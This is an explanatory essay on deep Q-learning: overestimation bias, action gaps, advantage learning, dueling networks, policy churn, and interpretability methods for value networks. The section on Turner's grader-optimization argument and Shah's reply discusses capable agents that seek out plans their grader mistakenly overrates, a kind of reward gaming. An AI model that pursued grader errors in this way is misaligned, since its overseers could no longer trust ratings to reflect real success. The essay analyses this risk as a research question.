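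An agent that aimed to maximize return, and knew which of its estimates were rough, would lower those estimates before comparing them. The standard statistical method is to shrink each estimate towards a prior expectation, with more shrinkage for noisier estimates. How well this works depends on how accurate the prior and the assumed noise levels are. A DQN can't do this because its network outputs one number for each action, with no measure of that number's reliability. If two actions both have a Q-value of 0.6, one after thousands of tries and the other after none, greedy selection treats them as equally good.

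### Turner's argument against grader-optimization

In 2022, Turner made a related argument about much more capable systems. He considered designs in which one part of an AI, the actor, proposes plans and another, the grader, rates them. Designers who want diamonds might build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, and an actor whose goal is to find the plan with the highest rating. Turner calls this grader-optimization, and argues that such an actor is optimizing for high ratings rather than diamonds. If the grader would mistakenly give some plan an enormous rating, the actor has a reason to look for that plan, and a more capable actor is more likely to find it.

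He illustrates this with two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One comes to value working hard, and the other comes to value doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard. At first they behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing, rates plans that involve him a little too highly, so the second child starts spending more time near the gym teacher. As this child gets more intelligent, he finds stranger ways to get a high rating that have less and less to do with school.

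Turner's argument is about what motivates a trained agent, so it doesn't cover every use of ratings in training. It applies even if the actor doesn't tamper with the grader. Turner doesn't object to all choices based on ratings. According to him, a person whose only goal is to find the plan he would rate as most fun is a grader-optimizer, but a person who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not. Turner has admitted that he finds the difference hard to define exactly.

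His alternative is an agent that values diamonds directly. Such an agent can also overrate a plan, but it doesn't search for plans it would overrate, and it will try to avoid them if it understands the danger.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepted that the danger is real but replied that direct values face a similar one, because instilling them can go wrong too. If the designers mistake pictures of diamonds for diamonds and reward the agent for producing them, the agent may come to value the pictures and pursue them just as hard. Shah therefore thinks that Turner compares a flawed grader with successfully instilled values. He adds that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the actor can't find its mistakes. He also doubts that considering just two or three plans makes an agent safe, since its safety then depends on how it came up with those plans.

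Turner answered that values can be imperfect without leading to disaster, whereas a single badly overrated plan can ruin a grader-optimizer that searches through all possible plans. Shah has a good point that Turner's comparison leaves out the difficulty of instilling values. But his reply doesn't weaken the claim that searching for high ratings also means searching for errors in the ratings. The two mainly disagree about which kind of agent would be easier to build safely.

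### Does a DQN fit the description?

Turner later clarified that in grader-optimization, the actor optimizes mainly or only the grader's output. Read literally, this covers a DQN, where the value network is the grader and the argmax is the actor. Apart from exploration, only the network's output affects the choice of action.

But a DQN's argmax only compares a small set of button presses on a screen that it didn't select. It doesn't invent plans or search for ways to fool the network. Turner expects the problem to be mild when an agent has only a few possible actions. Byrnes suggested that Turner's real objection is to simple, unchanging graders that have to rate an enormous range of options. A frozen DQN's grader is unchanging, but it only has to rate a few options.

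Byrnes also distinguishes an agent that does whatever it rates most highly from one that thinks about how to get high ratings. He considers the first description almost trivially true of any agent with a grader. The second fits a hedonist, who plans around his own good feelings. A DQN fits only the first, because it can't make plans about its own outputs.

Bootstrapping makes a DQN somewhat more like a grader-optimizer than this suggests. Greedy selection compares only the actions available now, but training passes overestimated values back to the states that lead to them. The agent in the earlier example learned to enter a room full of worthless actions because its estimates inside the room were too high. No part of the agent searched for errors, but it still learned a path to them. In a long game, such a path could begin many moves before the state with the overestimated value.

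Shah also argued that if an agent can't reflect on its own ratings, a rating can be called an error only by some outside standard. This seems right for a frozen DQN. The 0.054 for entering the room is wrong only relative to the return that the designers wanted the network to predict. While a DQN is still learning, the rewards it observes provide another standard.

### Errors that experience corrects and errors it never tests

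An agent that is still learning tends to test its overestimates, because it acts on them. In the three-cell table, a single step corrected the false 5. Correction takes longer in the noise-free version of the A-and-B environment. All the entries start at 0, which is too high for the actions in B, and the maximum there stays at 0 while any action is untried. Q-learning therefore has to try all 20 actions before it learns that moving left is a mistake.

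Xue and colleagues point out that an agent exploring with a single network favours the actions it overestimates, so much of its experience comes from poor ones. DVQN therefore trains two Q-networks with different starting weights and chooses actions by the average of their estimates.

Designers sometimes make an agent optimistic on purpose by adding a bonus to actions whose values are uncertain, and the bonus shrinks as the agent learns more about those actions. Overestimation bias instead arises from the updates themselves, and van Hasselt and colleagues call it "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty". More experience may not remove it. In the world without reward, if every round of training brings new errors of the same size, the Q-values will still be 0.54 on average however many zeros the agent receives.

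Other overestimates survive because the agent no longer visits the states where they occur. A replay buffer contains old transitions, some of which lead to states the current policy avoids. The target for such a transition uses the highest estimate in the state it leads to, which may be for an action the agent has never tried there. The agent won't correct this estimate unless it returns to the state and takes the action, which a learner limited to a fixed dataset can't do.

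Underestimates are harder to discover, since greedy selection steers the agent away from them. Suppose the agent in the three-cell world always starts in cell 1, which now also has a door that ends the episode with a reward of 0.6. Its entry for the door is correct, but its entry for moving right is 0.5 instead of 0.81. Without exploration, the agent takes the door in every episode. A random step to the right would soon correct the entry here, but in a large game an action may lead to reward only after a long sequence of moves that random exploration is unlikely to complete. Comparing predictions with returns, as van Hasselt and colleagues did for Atari, wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the agent predicts 0.6 and receives 0.6 every time.

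## Action gaps: correct order without correct magnitudes

The agent with the door would have chosen correctly if its entry for moving right had been any number above 0.6. The true value was 0.81, but 0.61 or 600 would have produced the same move. Greedy selection uses only the order of the Q-values in a state, so the accuracy an agent needs depends on how far apart the true values are.

The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. In the three-cell world, the gap is 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081 in cell 1, 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171 in cell 2 and 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 in cell 3.

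### Harmless and harmful errors

An error that both actions share doesn't affect the choice. If an experimenter adds 100 to both entries for cell 1, the agent still moves right. But in the earlier example, errors of only about 0.05 in opposite directions trapped the agent in cell 1, because they made the entry for left (0.779) higher than the entry for right (0.76).

The extra 100 is harmless only while learning is off. With learning on and a step size of 1, the agent's next move right from cell 1 corrects the Q-value for moving right to 0.81 but leaves the Q-value for moving left at 100.729. The agent therefore moves left on its next visit to cell 1. Each move left lowers that Q-value by 10%, so it takes 46 of them before the agent moves right again. This happens because the TD target depends on the magnitude of the next state's Q-values, even though the greedy choice within a state depends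 only on their order.

Errors smaller than half the action gap never change the greedy choice. If no estimate in a state is off by more than $\delta$, the best action's estimate is at least its true value minus $\delta$, and any other action's estimate is at most its true value plus $\delta$. A wrong action can therefore have the highest estimate only if the gap is $2\delta$ or less. Half the gap in cell 1 is 0.0405, which is why errors of 0.05 could trap the agent there.

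Larger errors can reduce the agent's return, but if all errors are at most $\delta$, the greedy agent loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$, as derived earlier. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, slightly tightened an older bound of this kind and extended it to Q-learning. They offered it as a partial justification for approximating values, because it shows that small errors cannot cause arbitrarily bad performance.

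In the three-cell world, an agent whose errors all stay below 0.0405 loses nothing. With errors just above that, it can lose the whole 0.81, which matches the bound of 2 × 0.0405 / 0.1. An agent stuck in cell 1 gives up the gap of 0.081 on every move, and the discounted sum 0.081 + 0.9 × 0.081 + … is 0.81. In general, a greedy agent's lost return is the discounted sum of what it gives up with each wrong choice.

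### Why rough estimates are often enough

Practitioners have often noticed that an agent plays almost perfectly while its Q-values are still far from $Q^*$. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this by running value iteration on a chain of 500 states with a discount of 0.95. After $k$ rounds, the largest error had shrunk roughly in proportion to $\gamma^k$, but the loss in return in proportion to $\gamma^{1.85k}$. At these rates, 50 rounds reduce the error to about 8% of its original size and the loss to less than 1%.

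Farahmand's explanation is that the chain has few states with small gaps. Suppose that the share of states with a gap between 0 and $t$ is at most $c\,t^\zeta$, where each state counts according to how often the optimal policy visits it. The larger $\zeta$ is, the rarer small gaps are. If all errors are at most $\delta$, the agent can make a costly mistake only where the gap is at most $2\delta$. Such states make up a share of at most $c\,(2\delta)^\zeta$, and each mistake gives up at most $2\delta$. For problems with two actions, multiplying the two gives

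$$\text{average loss} \ \le\ C\,c\,(2\delta)^{1+\zeta}$$

The constant $C$ accounts for losses adding up over time and is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$. Without any assumption about gaps, $\zeta$ is 0 and the bound is proportional to the error, as before. With $\zeta = 1$, halving the errors cuts the bound to a quarter. But $C$ also grows if the agent can enter states the optimal policy rarely visits, and it is infinite if the agent can reach states the optimal policy never visits. The result explains why rough values often work, but it guarantees little for an agent whose mistakes lead it into such states.

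The same reasoning suggests keeping only the greedy choices, without the Q-values. In *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) estimate Q-values at a sample of states and then train a classifier to reproduce the greedy choices, because a good policy is sometimes simpler to represent than good values. Each of the classifier's mistakes counts in proportion to the estimated gap, so errors at ten states with gaps of 0.01 count less in total than an error at one state with a gap of 0.5. The sizes of the Q-values therefore affect training, but the resulting policy stores only which action to take.

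A large gap makes a mistake costly but unlikely, and a small gap makes it likely but cheap. According to Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, noise therefore does the most harm when it is about as large as the gap. For example, suppose the estimated difference between two actions has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1:

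| True gap | Chance of choosing wrongly | Average loss per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46% | 0.0046 |
| 0.075 | 23% | 0.017 |
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 0.0004 |

These figures assume that the agent faces new noise at every choice. A frozen agent with no randomness makes the same mistake whenever it returns to a state, so in cell 1 a loss of 0.081 per move grows into the loss of the whole return. Large gaps don't always protect an agent either. As Fox and colleagues point out, a much worse action can still look best if it leads to states whose values are badly overestimated.

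### Distorting Q-values to widen the gaps

Gaps tend to be small in video games because each action lasts only a fraction of a second. Suppose the agent in the corridor chose actions ten times as often, moved a tenth as far with each one, and had the same discount per unit of time. In a state worth 0.9, the gap would fall from 0.171 to about 0.019, so the Q-values would have to be about nine times as accurate to guarantee the right choice.

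Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, trace part of the difficulty to the definition of $Q^*$. In their example, an agent has an endless supply of cake. Eating gives a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of moving the agent permanently to a bad state, which makes eating slightly worse than abstaining. The optimal Q-value of eating is the return from eating once and then abstaining forever. But an agent that mistakenly gives eating the higher Q-value will eat at every opportunity, which is worse than eating once.

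Their consistent Bellman operator is an update rule that removes part of this mismatch. If an action leaves the state unchanged, the rule assumes that the agent will take the same action again:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\begin{cases} r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') & \text{if } s' \ne s \\ r + \gamma\, Q(s,a) & \text{if } s' = s \end{cases}$$

In cell 1 of the corridor, moving left leaves the agent where it is. Under the new rule, the value of moving left must satisfy $Q = 0.9\,Q$, so it is 0, the return of an agent that keeps moving left. The gap in cell 1 grows from 0.081 to 0.81, and errors of 0.05 can no longer trap the agent.

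In a video game, the screen rarely stays exactly the same, so this rule seldom applies. Advantage learning, which Bellemare and colleagues adapted from a method that Leemon Baird proposed in 1999, lowers the value of every action that isn't currently the best:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,] - \alpha\,\big[\max_b Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that sets the strength of the penalty. (It isn't the step size.) Once learning has converged, each gap is $1/(1-\alpha)$ times its original size. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the gaps in the corridor become ten times as large:

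| Cell | Right, all three rules | Left, $Q^*$ | Left, consistent operator | Left, advantage learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.729 | −0.81 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.9 |

The corridor has no negative rewards, so the entry of −0.9 can't be an accurate prediction of return. But it makes it much harder for estimation errors to change the correct choice in cell 3.

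Bellemare and colleagues prove that such a rule can lower each ordinary target by any amount up to the penalty in advantage learning and still lead to an optimal greedy policy. If the agent can represent its Q-values exactly, the highest Q-value in each state converges to the correct return. The Q-values of suboptimal actions stay below it but don't have to converge. One of these rules, which the researchers describe as a curiosity, leaves a Q-value unchanged unless the update would affect the greedy choice.

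They tested the idea on 60 Atari games, with a one-in-four chance at every frame that the game would ignore the agent's new action and repeat the old one. They changed only DQN's update rule. Advantage learning scored significantly higher than DQN on 37 games and lower on one. A variant that also favours repeating the same action scored significantly higher on 35 and lower on one. In a separate comparison under DQN's original conditions, advantage learning had a median score improvement of 8.4% and a mean improvement of 27.0%, while the variant had a median of 9.1% and a mean of 32.5%.

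These results show that making Q-values less faithful to $Q^*$ can improve play, but wider gaps may not be the only reason. In an episode of Space Invaders, the new rules also gave lower and more realistic values for the best action. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that wider gaps reduce overestimation, which is worst when Q-values are close together. The experiments don't separate this effect from the direct benefit of making the choice of action harder for errors to change.

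### The cost of widening a gap too early

Advantage learning lowers the target for every action except the one that currently has the highest Q-value, which may be the wrong one. Suppose the entries for cell 1 are 0.78 for left and 0.5 for right, while those for cell 2 are correct. With a step size of 1, an ordinary update would raise the entry for right to 0.81 and immediately correct the choice. With $\alpha = 0.9$, advantage learning subtracts 0.9 × 0.28 from that target, so the entry rises only to 0.558 and left remains the greedy choice.

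Zhang, Gan and Tan (2022), in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning*, tested this on a chain of 11 states. The largest reward, 3, is at the left end, but the agent must first cross states that give −1, while the states on the right give 1. Moving left is always optimal, although each move has a 30% chance of going the wrong way. Starting with all values at zero and using a perfect model of the chain, they counted how many rounds of updates each rule needed to produce the optimal policy, then measured its average action gap.

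| Update rule | Rounds until optimal | Average action gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bellman update | 78 | 1.65 |
| Advantage learning | 138 | 163.33 |
| Clipped advantage learning | 113 | 15.71 |

Early in training, the nearby rewards on the right make moving right look better, and advantage learning then widens this mistaken gap. Clipped advantage learning penalizes only actions whose Q-values are already close to the highest, so a good action that starts with a much lower Q-value can catch up sooner.

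The chain is a hard case for advantage learning because its best reward lies behind a stretch of penalties. It also has no estimation noise, so the benefit of wider gaps doesn't appear there. The Atari results suggest that this benefit often outweighs the delay when a network's estimates are rough, but a designer can't determine from either experiment how wide the gaps should be in a new task.

### Learning state values and advantages separately

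In cell 1, about 0.77 of each Q-value is common to both actions, and only about 0.04 in either direction separates them. A network that gave both actions a value of 0.77 would have small errors but no basis for choosing. One remedy is to learn the two parts separately:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is a value for the state, and the advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better or worse the action is than that value. $V(s)$ is the same for every action, so greedy selection depends only on the advantages. During learning, updating $V(s)$ from experience with one action also adjusts the estimates for all the others in that state.

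The split isn't unique, because adding 100 to $V(s)$ and subtracting 100 from every advantage leaves the Q-values unchanged. The dueling network, which Ziyu Wang and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes it unique by subtracting the average advantage from each advantage. With correct Q-values in cell 1, the state value is then 0.7695, and the advantages are 0.0405 for right and −0.0405 for left.

Daley, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values*, propose a different solution, regularized dueling Q-learning. It penalizes large state values and advantages, which pushes the method toward the smallest numbers that add up to the correct Q-values. In its tabular form, starting from zeros, it would split the Q-values in cell 1 into a state value of 0.513 and advantages of 0.297 for right and 0.216 for left. This state value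 is neither the cell's optimal value nor the average of its Q-values, but the gap between the two actions is still 0.081.

They compared regularized dueling with DQN and the dueling network on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. Over 30 runs per game, it scored significantly higher than both on all five, although they hadn't tuned the strength of its penalty. Neither DQN nor the dueling network was clearly better than the other. Regularized dueling thus did best, though its parts had the loosest connection to state values and advantages in the usual sense. Its Q-values were still trained toward the ordinary TD target, so this doesn't show that accurate Q-values are unnecessary for learning.

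Daley and colleagues found less benefit in QV-learning. QVMAX, the usual version for learning optimal play, can settle on wrong values because its state values depend on rewards from exploratory actions. Their corrected version was no faster than Q-learning. Xue and colleagues had more success with a different version.

### Policy churn

If small errors can reorder actions, each training update may change many of an agent's choices. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared two copies of a network, one update apart, and measured how often the action with the highest Q-value differed on states from the replay buffer.

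On 15 Atari games, a single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for Double DQN and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network. A Double DQN update uses only 32 transitions, so most of these states weren't in the batch. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured number was about one. Over the ten million updates of a full training run, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times.

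These changes don't stop when the agent has learned to play well. On Pong, where the final policy was arguably optimal, each update still changed the agent's choice in several percent of states. Schaul and colleagues think scores stay high because many different policies are equally good. For example, a falling character may not respond to the controls, and going up and then left may lead to the same place as going left and then up. They didn't measure how many of the changes are harmless in this way, but most were between actions whose effects sometimes differ.

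To look for the cause, Schaul and colleagues continued training partly trained agents under different conditions. Churn remained high when they fixed the data distribution or replaced the bootstrapped targets with observed returns. It fell sharply when they froze enough of the network to leave only linear learning. Advantage learning also reduced it substantially, which suggests that small action gaps contribute. They conclude that churn probably comes from noisy updates to a deep network, where a change for one state can affect all the others.

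Churn also helps the agent explore. When the researchers turned off random exploration after the first 2% of training, Double DQN still learned well in many games because its changing choices supplied enough variety. When they also made the agent act on the target network, which changes only occasionally, its performance collapsed in most games.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, treat churn mainly as a problem. They argue that changes in values and policy can amplify each other from one update to the next. Their method penalizes changes in the network's outputs on a separate batch of states, and they report that it reduces churn and improves learning in value-based and policy-gradient agents. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because agents may need some churn but much less than they have. Schaul and colleagues found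 that most of the exploration benefit remained when the agent acted on a copy of the network refreshed only about every 1,000 updates.

Because of churn, some of a frozen DQN's choices depend on exactly when training stopped. A copy saved one update later could choose differently in 9% of states and still earn about the same score. An observer who sees the agent move left in one of those states learns little about which rewards it predicts.

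### From good play to accurate predictions

The argument that a value-based agent maximizes return relies on its Q-values predicting return, but good play doesn't show that they do. In the corridor, the tables for $Q^*$ and advantage learning produce identical behaviour, although the advantage-learning table contains values of −0.9, a return that can't occur. The preferences that REINFORCE learned, about 2.3 for right and −2.3 for left, don't estimate anything, but a greedy agent would still walk straight to the coin if an experimenter copied them into its Q-table.

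Good play is evidence only that the agent's Q-values usually rank the best action, or one nearly as good, first in the states it visits. This ranking was enough for some of the unstable DQNs described earlier to play reasonably well.

Q-values can be accurate even though the agent uses only their order to choose actions. Double DQN's predictions, for example, were fairly close to the returns it obtained. But after learning stops, an agent with accurate Q-values and one with badly distorted Q-values make the same choices as long as both rank the actions in the same order.

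In a changed environment, the order of the Q-values may also change. If the coin moves to the other end of the corridor, a network that gave right a higher Q-value than left may or may not now give left the higher value, depending on which features of the screen it uses to compute them.

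## What the value network in a deep Q-learning agent represents

In the corridor, a DQN's value network could compute the correct values for moving right (0.81, 0.9 and 1) from the agent's distance to the coin, its distance to the red tile, or the cell it is in. The network would output the same Q-values on every training screen in all three cases, so researchers have to look inside it or change its input to find out which one it uses.

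### Information, dependence and content

People who ask what a network represents may be asking what information an observer could decode from its activations, the numbers its internal units output for a given screen. They may instead be asking which features of the screen its Q-values causally depend on, or how to describe its content in ordinary words, such as "this unit detects coins" or "this unit expects a reward."

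Researchers often study decodable information with linear probes. They record the activations $h$ for many screens and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ predicts some property, such as the distance to the coin. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes probes as tests of what information is present in a network's hidden states. A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses that information. Probes can also succeed when there is nothing meaningful to find. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which probes reached high accuracy on random control tasks.

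One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on the raw input. If that probe does equally well, the original probe may have computed the property itself. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this comparison when probing a box-pushing agent for its upcoming moves. The paper's main probes have only 160 or 1,440 parameters, which makes overfitting unlikely.

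A probe also can't separate properties that always vary together. In the corridor, a linear function of the cell number matches the returns for moving right to within 0.004. A probe for return would therefore succeed even on a network that encoded only the agent's position.

To establish causal dependence, a researcher has to change the screen or the activations and see whether the Q-values change. One way to change the activations is to add more of the direction $w$ that a probe has found. This edit works best if the network stores the property as a direction. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), there is good evidence that networks store some concepts as directions, but also substantial evidence that they don't store all of them that way.

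| Method | What the researcher does | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding map | Places screens with similar activations close together | Decodable information |
| Linear probe | Predicts a property from the activations | Decodable information |
| Saliency map | Measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the image | Dependence on pixels, for one screen |
| Change to the game | Moves or removes an object and redraws the screen | Dependence on objects |
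| Change to activations | Edits the network's internal numbers | Whether later layers use the information |

No single method settles what a feature in the value network represents. A coin detector, for example, should respond to coins in unfamiliar places and not to other things that appeared where the coins were in training. Calling a feature a coin detector therefore requires support from many different tests.

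### Groups of game states in DQN

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) trained DQNs on three Atari games and recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer for 120,000 game states. They mapped the states with t-SNE, an algorithm that places states with similar activations near each other, and coloured the map by Q-value and by hand-picked features such as the position of the ball.

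In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around above it. The DQN's map had one region for states where the agent was digging a tunnel on the left and another for states after the tunnel was finished. Within each region, states formed smaller clusters according to the ball's position and direction. Once play entered the digging region, it stayed there until the tunnel was complete. The predicted value rose as bricks disappeared from the tunnel and peaked when it opened, just before the agent started scoring quickly.

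One cluster came from a bug that sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states the same high values as states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the representation reflects the game's dynamics as well as its pixels. This fits a theoretical result in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) that TD learning can make a representation reflect which states lead to which. Two states that lead to the same place tend to have similar TD targets even if they look different.

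Seaquest shows how information can be present in the network without raising the predicted value. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and picks up divers, but divers only earn points once six are aboard and the submarine surfaces. The DQN scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. Its map separated states with a diver on board from states without one, so an observer could decode this information. But the Q-values mostly followed the oxygen level and the number of enemies, and neither carrying a diver nor having one within reach raised them. Carrying a diver still affected behaviour, because the player loses a life by surfacing without one and the agent had learned not to do so. The diver therefore seems to have changed the order of the Q-values in some states without raising the highest one.

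Whether the network was wrong about divers depends on which return its Q-values are supposed to predict. They were clearly too low as estimates of $Q^*$, since a good player earns a lot from divers. But they were more reasonable as forecasts of this agent's own rewards, because it never collected more than two divers.

In Pacman, a bonus box is worth 100 points, but reward clipping made it count the same as a single pellet. The network predicted lower values for states with a visible box than for other states, which Zahavy and colleagues attribute to clipping. Clipping explains why the box didn't raise the predicted value, but something else must have lowered it, perhaps the number of pellets left when a box appears.

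Zahavy and colleagues also had an algorithm group the states, because hand-picked colours can make a map look more orderly than it is. For each game they tried 10,000 random groupings, and none did better than the one they had chosen. They then calculated each group's value from the rewards and transitions between groups, and the results were close to the DQN's estimates. This supports the groupings, but the evidence is weakened because the algorithm used the Q-values to form the groups and the researchers preferred groupings whose values matched the DQN's estimates.

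### Saliency maps and counterfactual tests

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image to which a network's output is most sensitive. Some methods calculate the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, while others blur a small region or mask an object and measure how much the output changes. A map of the highest Q-value can highlight pixels that don't affect the agent's choice. If changing a pixel raises every Q-value equally, for example, the pixel will stand out on the map, but the greedy action will stay the same.

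In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps in 11 papers on deep reinforcement learning. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. In the Seaquest study, for example, Zahavy and colleagues claimed that the network noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could refute this. A saliency map alone can't show a misunderstanding, but one could at least swap divers for enemies and compare how the agent shoots at them.

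The researchers also tested a popular explanation of play in Breakout, that agents learn to aim the ball at tunnels. On one screen, the saliency map was bright around the tunnel in the bricks, which seems to support this. Using a version of the game whose state they could edit, they moved the tunnel to the other side of the screen, first by mirroring only the bricks and then by mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together. If the agent aimed at tunnels in general, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel, but it didn't in either test.

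Editing the game has an advantage over blurring pixels because it produces a screen that could occur in the game. A blurred or partly masked screen may be so unlike the training data that the network's response to it is weak evidence of how it responds during normal play.

This experiment used actor-critic agents, not DQNs, but the objection applies to saliency maps of any network. The original map may have correctly shown which pixels mattered on that screen, but it was a mistake to infer a general concept from one arrangement of bricks. An agent that always digs on the left, as Zahavy's DQN did, has no need to recognize a tunnel on the right. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing them by changing the game.

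### A DQN with readable memories

Annasamy and Sycara (2019) made one of the few saliency claims backed by such a test, in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*. They built a modified DQN that is easier to inspect. It compresses each screen into 256 numbers and compares these with 20 stored vectors, called keys, for each action. Each key has a fixed value between −25 and 25, and the Q-value is the average of these values, weighted by how well the screen matches each key. For example, if a screen matches a key of value 25 with a weight of 0.8 and a key of value 5 with a weight of 0.2, the Q-value is 21. The network also learns to reconstruct screens from their compressed form, so the researchers could turn each key into a picture of the screens it represents.

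Annasamy and Sycara trained the network on eight Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the pictures for a return of 25 showed yellow blobs in many places. The two researchers suspected that the network had memorized positions of Pac-Man where a particular move had earned reward. They checked the pictures by comparing them directly with the current screen to choose actions. At best, these choices matched the agent's 31% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance, so the pictures explained some of the agent's choices but not most of them.

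The tests with altered games are more informative. When the researchers added a pellet next to a route the agent had followed in training, the agent continued along the route without eating the pellet. In Space Invaders, the agent had learned to clear a triangular formation by shooting from the far left. When the researchers turned the formation upside down, the agent used the same strategy and failed.

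Annasamy and Sycara conclude that the network's features are shallow and don't represent general relationships, such as that between Pac-Man and a pellet. They argue that even training on the optimal Q-values wouldn't favor learning these relationships if the network could fit the training data by memorizing positions. This is plausible, though they tested only a few hand-made situations. The network may also have represented the pellet when the agent ignored it, but still given the familiar move a higher Q-value. A probe for the pellet could have tested this.

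### Features needed for values but not for choices

Memorizing details can be necessary for predicting returns even when it is useless for choosing actions. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two randomly generated levels of Ninja, a game from the Procgen benchmark. Both levels start with essentially the same scene, and the best action is to move right. The agent receives 10 points for reaching the goal, which takes a standard agent 24 steps in one level and 50 in the other.

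With a discount of 0.99, the starting position is worth 10 × 0.99²⁴ ≈ 7.86 in the short level and 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 6.05 in the long one. The agent can't see how far away the goal is, so a network can only predict these values by recognizing the level. It might use the background, which is black in the short level and blue in the long one. The background doesn't affect the return, but a network that predicts a higher value when the background is black will be more accurate on these two levels, though it may be badly wrong in a new one.

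The advantages of the actions depend much less on the length of the level than the values do. If a step to the left adds two steps in total, moving right is better by 0.156 in the short level and 0.120 in the long one. That advantage differs by less than 0.04 between the levels, while the values differ by 1.81.

Raileanu and Fergus therefore train separate networks for the policy and the value, and have the policy network predict advantages instead of values. In one version, they also penalize the policy network if another network can tell from its features which of two screens came earlier in an episode. This discourages the policy network from storing how many steps remain. They report that the method set a new record on Procgen for performance on unseen levels.

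These experiments concern actor-critic agents, but the problem may be harder to avoid in a DQN. A DQN has no separate policy network, so it must use the same features to predict values and to rank actions. Features that improve its predictions of return on the training levels can therefore make its choices less reliable on other levels.

### Update rank

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far a network treats states separately. They take a sample of transitions from the replay buffer and, for each transition $j$, calculate how one training step on it would change the predicted value of every state $x_i$ in the sample:

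$$A_{ij} = V_{\theta_j}(x_i) - V_\theta(x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ are the current weights and $\theta_j$ the weights after the step. For a DQN, $V$ is the highest Q-value in the state. In the corridor, the matrices for a table and for a network that stores one number for all three cells might look like this:

$$A_{\text{table}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A_{\text{shared}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.3 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.3 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.3 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

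In the table, learning about one cell changes only that cell, while with the shared number it changes all three equally. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns it contains, which is 3 for the table and 1 for the shared number. Lyle and colleagues ignore negligible patterns by counting only the singular values (the patterns' strengths) that are more than a tenth of the largest. They call this count the update rank. A high update rank suggests that the network memorizes states separately, and a low one suggests that it generalizes between them.

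The measure can mislead when one update is much larger than the others. If the 0.4 in the table were a 4, the other two entries would fall below the threshold and the update rank would be 1, although the table would still treat every cell separately.

Lyle and colleagues trained DQNs on Atari games. The update rank started low but had risen significantly after 5 million frames, a small part of normal training. In games with frequent rewards, the update matrices came to resemble those of a lookup table. When there was no reward, the rank stayed low.

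They also compared two actor-critic agents, PPO and DAAC, on the 16 Procgen games, with 10 training levels per game. PPO used one network for both the policy and the value estimate, while DAAC used separate networks. DAAC's value network had a markedly higher update rank than the other networks in every game, at least early in training. The policy networks started with the lowest rank and overtook DAAC's value network only later.

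The contrast between value-based and policy-gradient learning is therefore clearest early in training. Policy and value networks are also hard to compare because Lyle and colleagues measured changes in action probabilities for policies and changes in predicted value for value networks. The difference between the two value networks is better evidence, since both output predicted values. Sharing a network with the policy tended to lower the value estimate's update rank, though the size of the drop varied widely between games.

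### Why TD learning separates neighbouring states

Lyle and colleagues trace this to the order in which TD learning corrects errors. When TD learning estimates a fixed policy's values in a table, each component of the error shrinks as $e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda)}$, where $t$ is training time. Here $\lambda$ is close to 1 for errors that neighbouring states share and can fall to −1 for errors that change sign at every step. TD learning therefore removes shared errors slowly and learns the differences between neighbouring states first.

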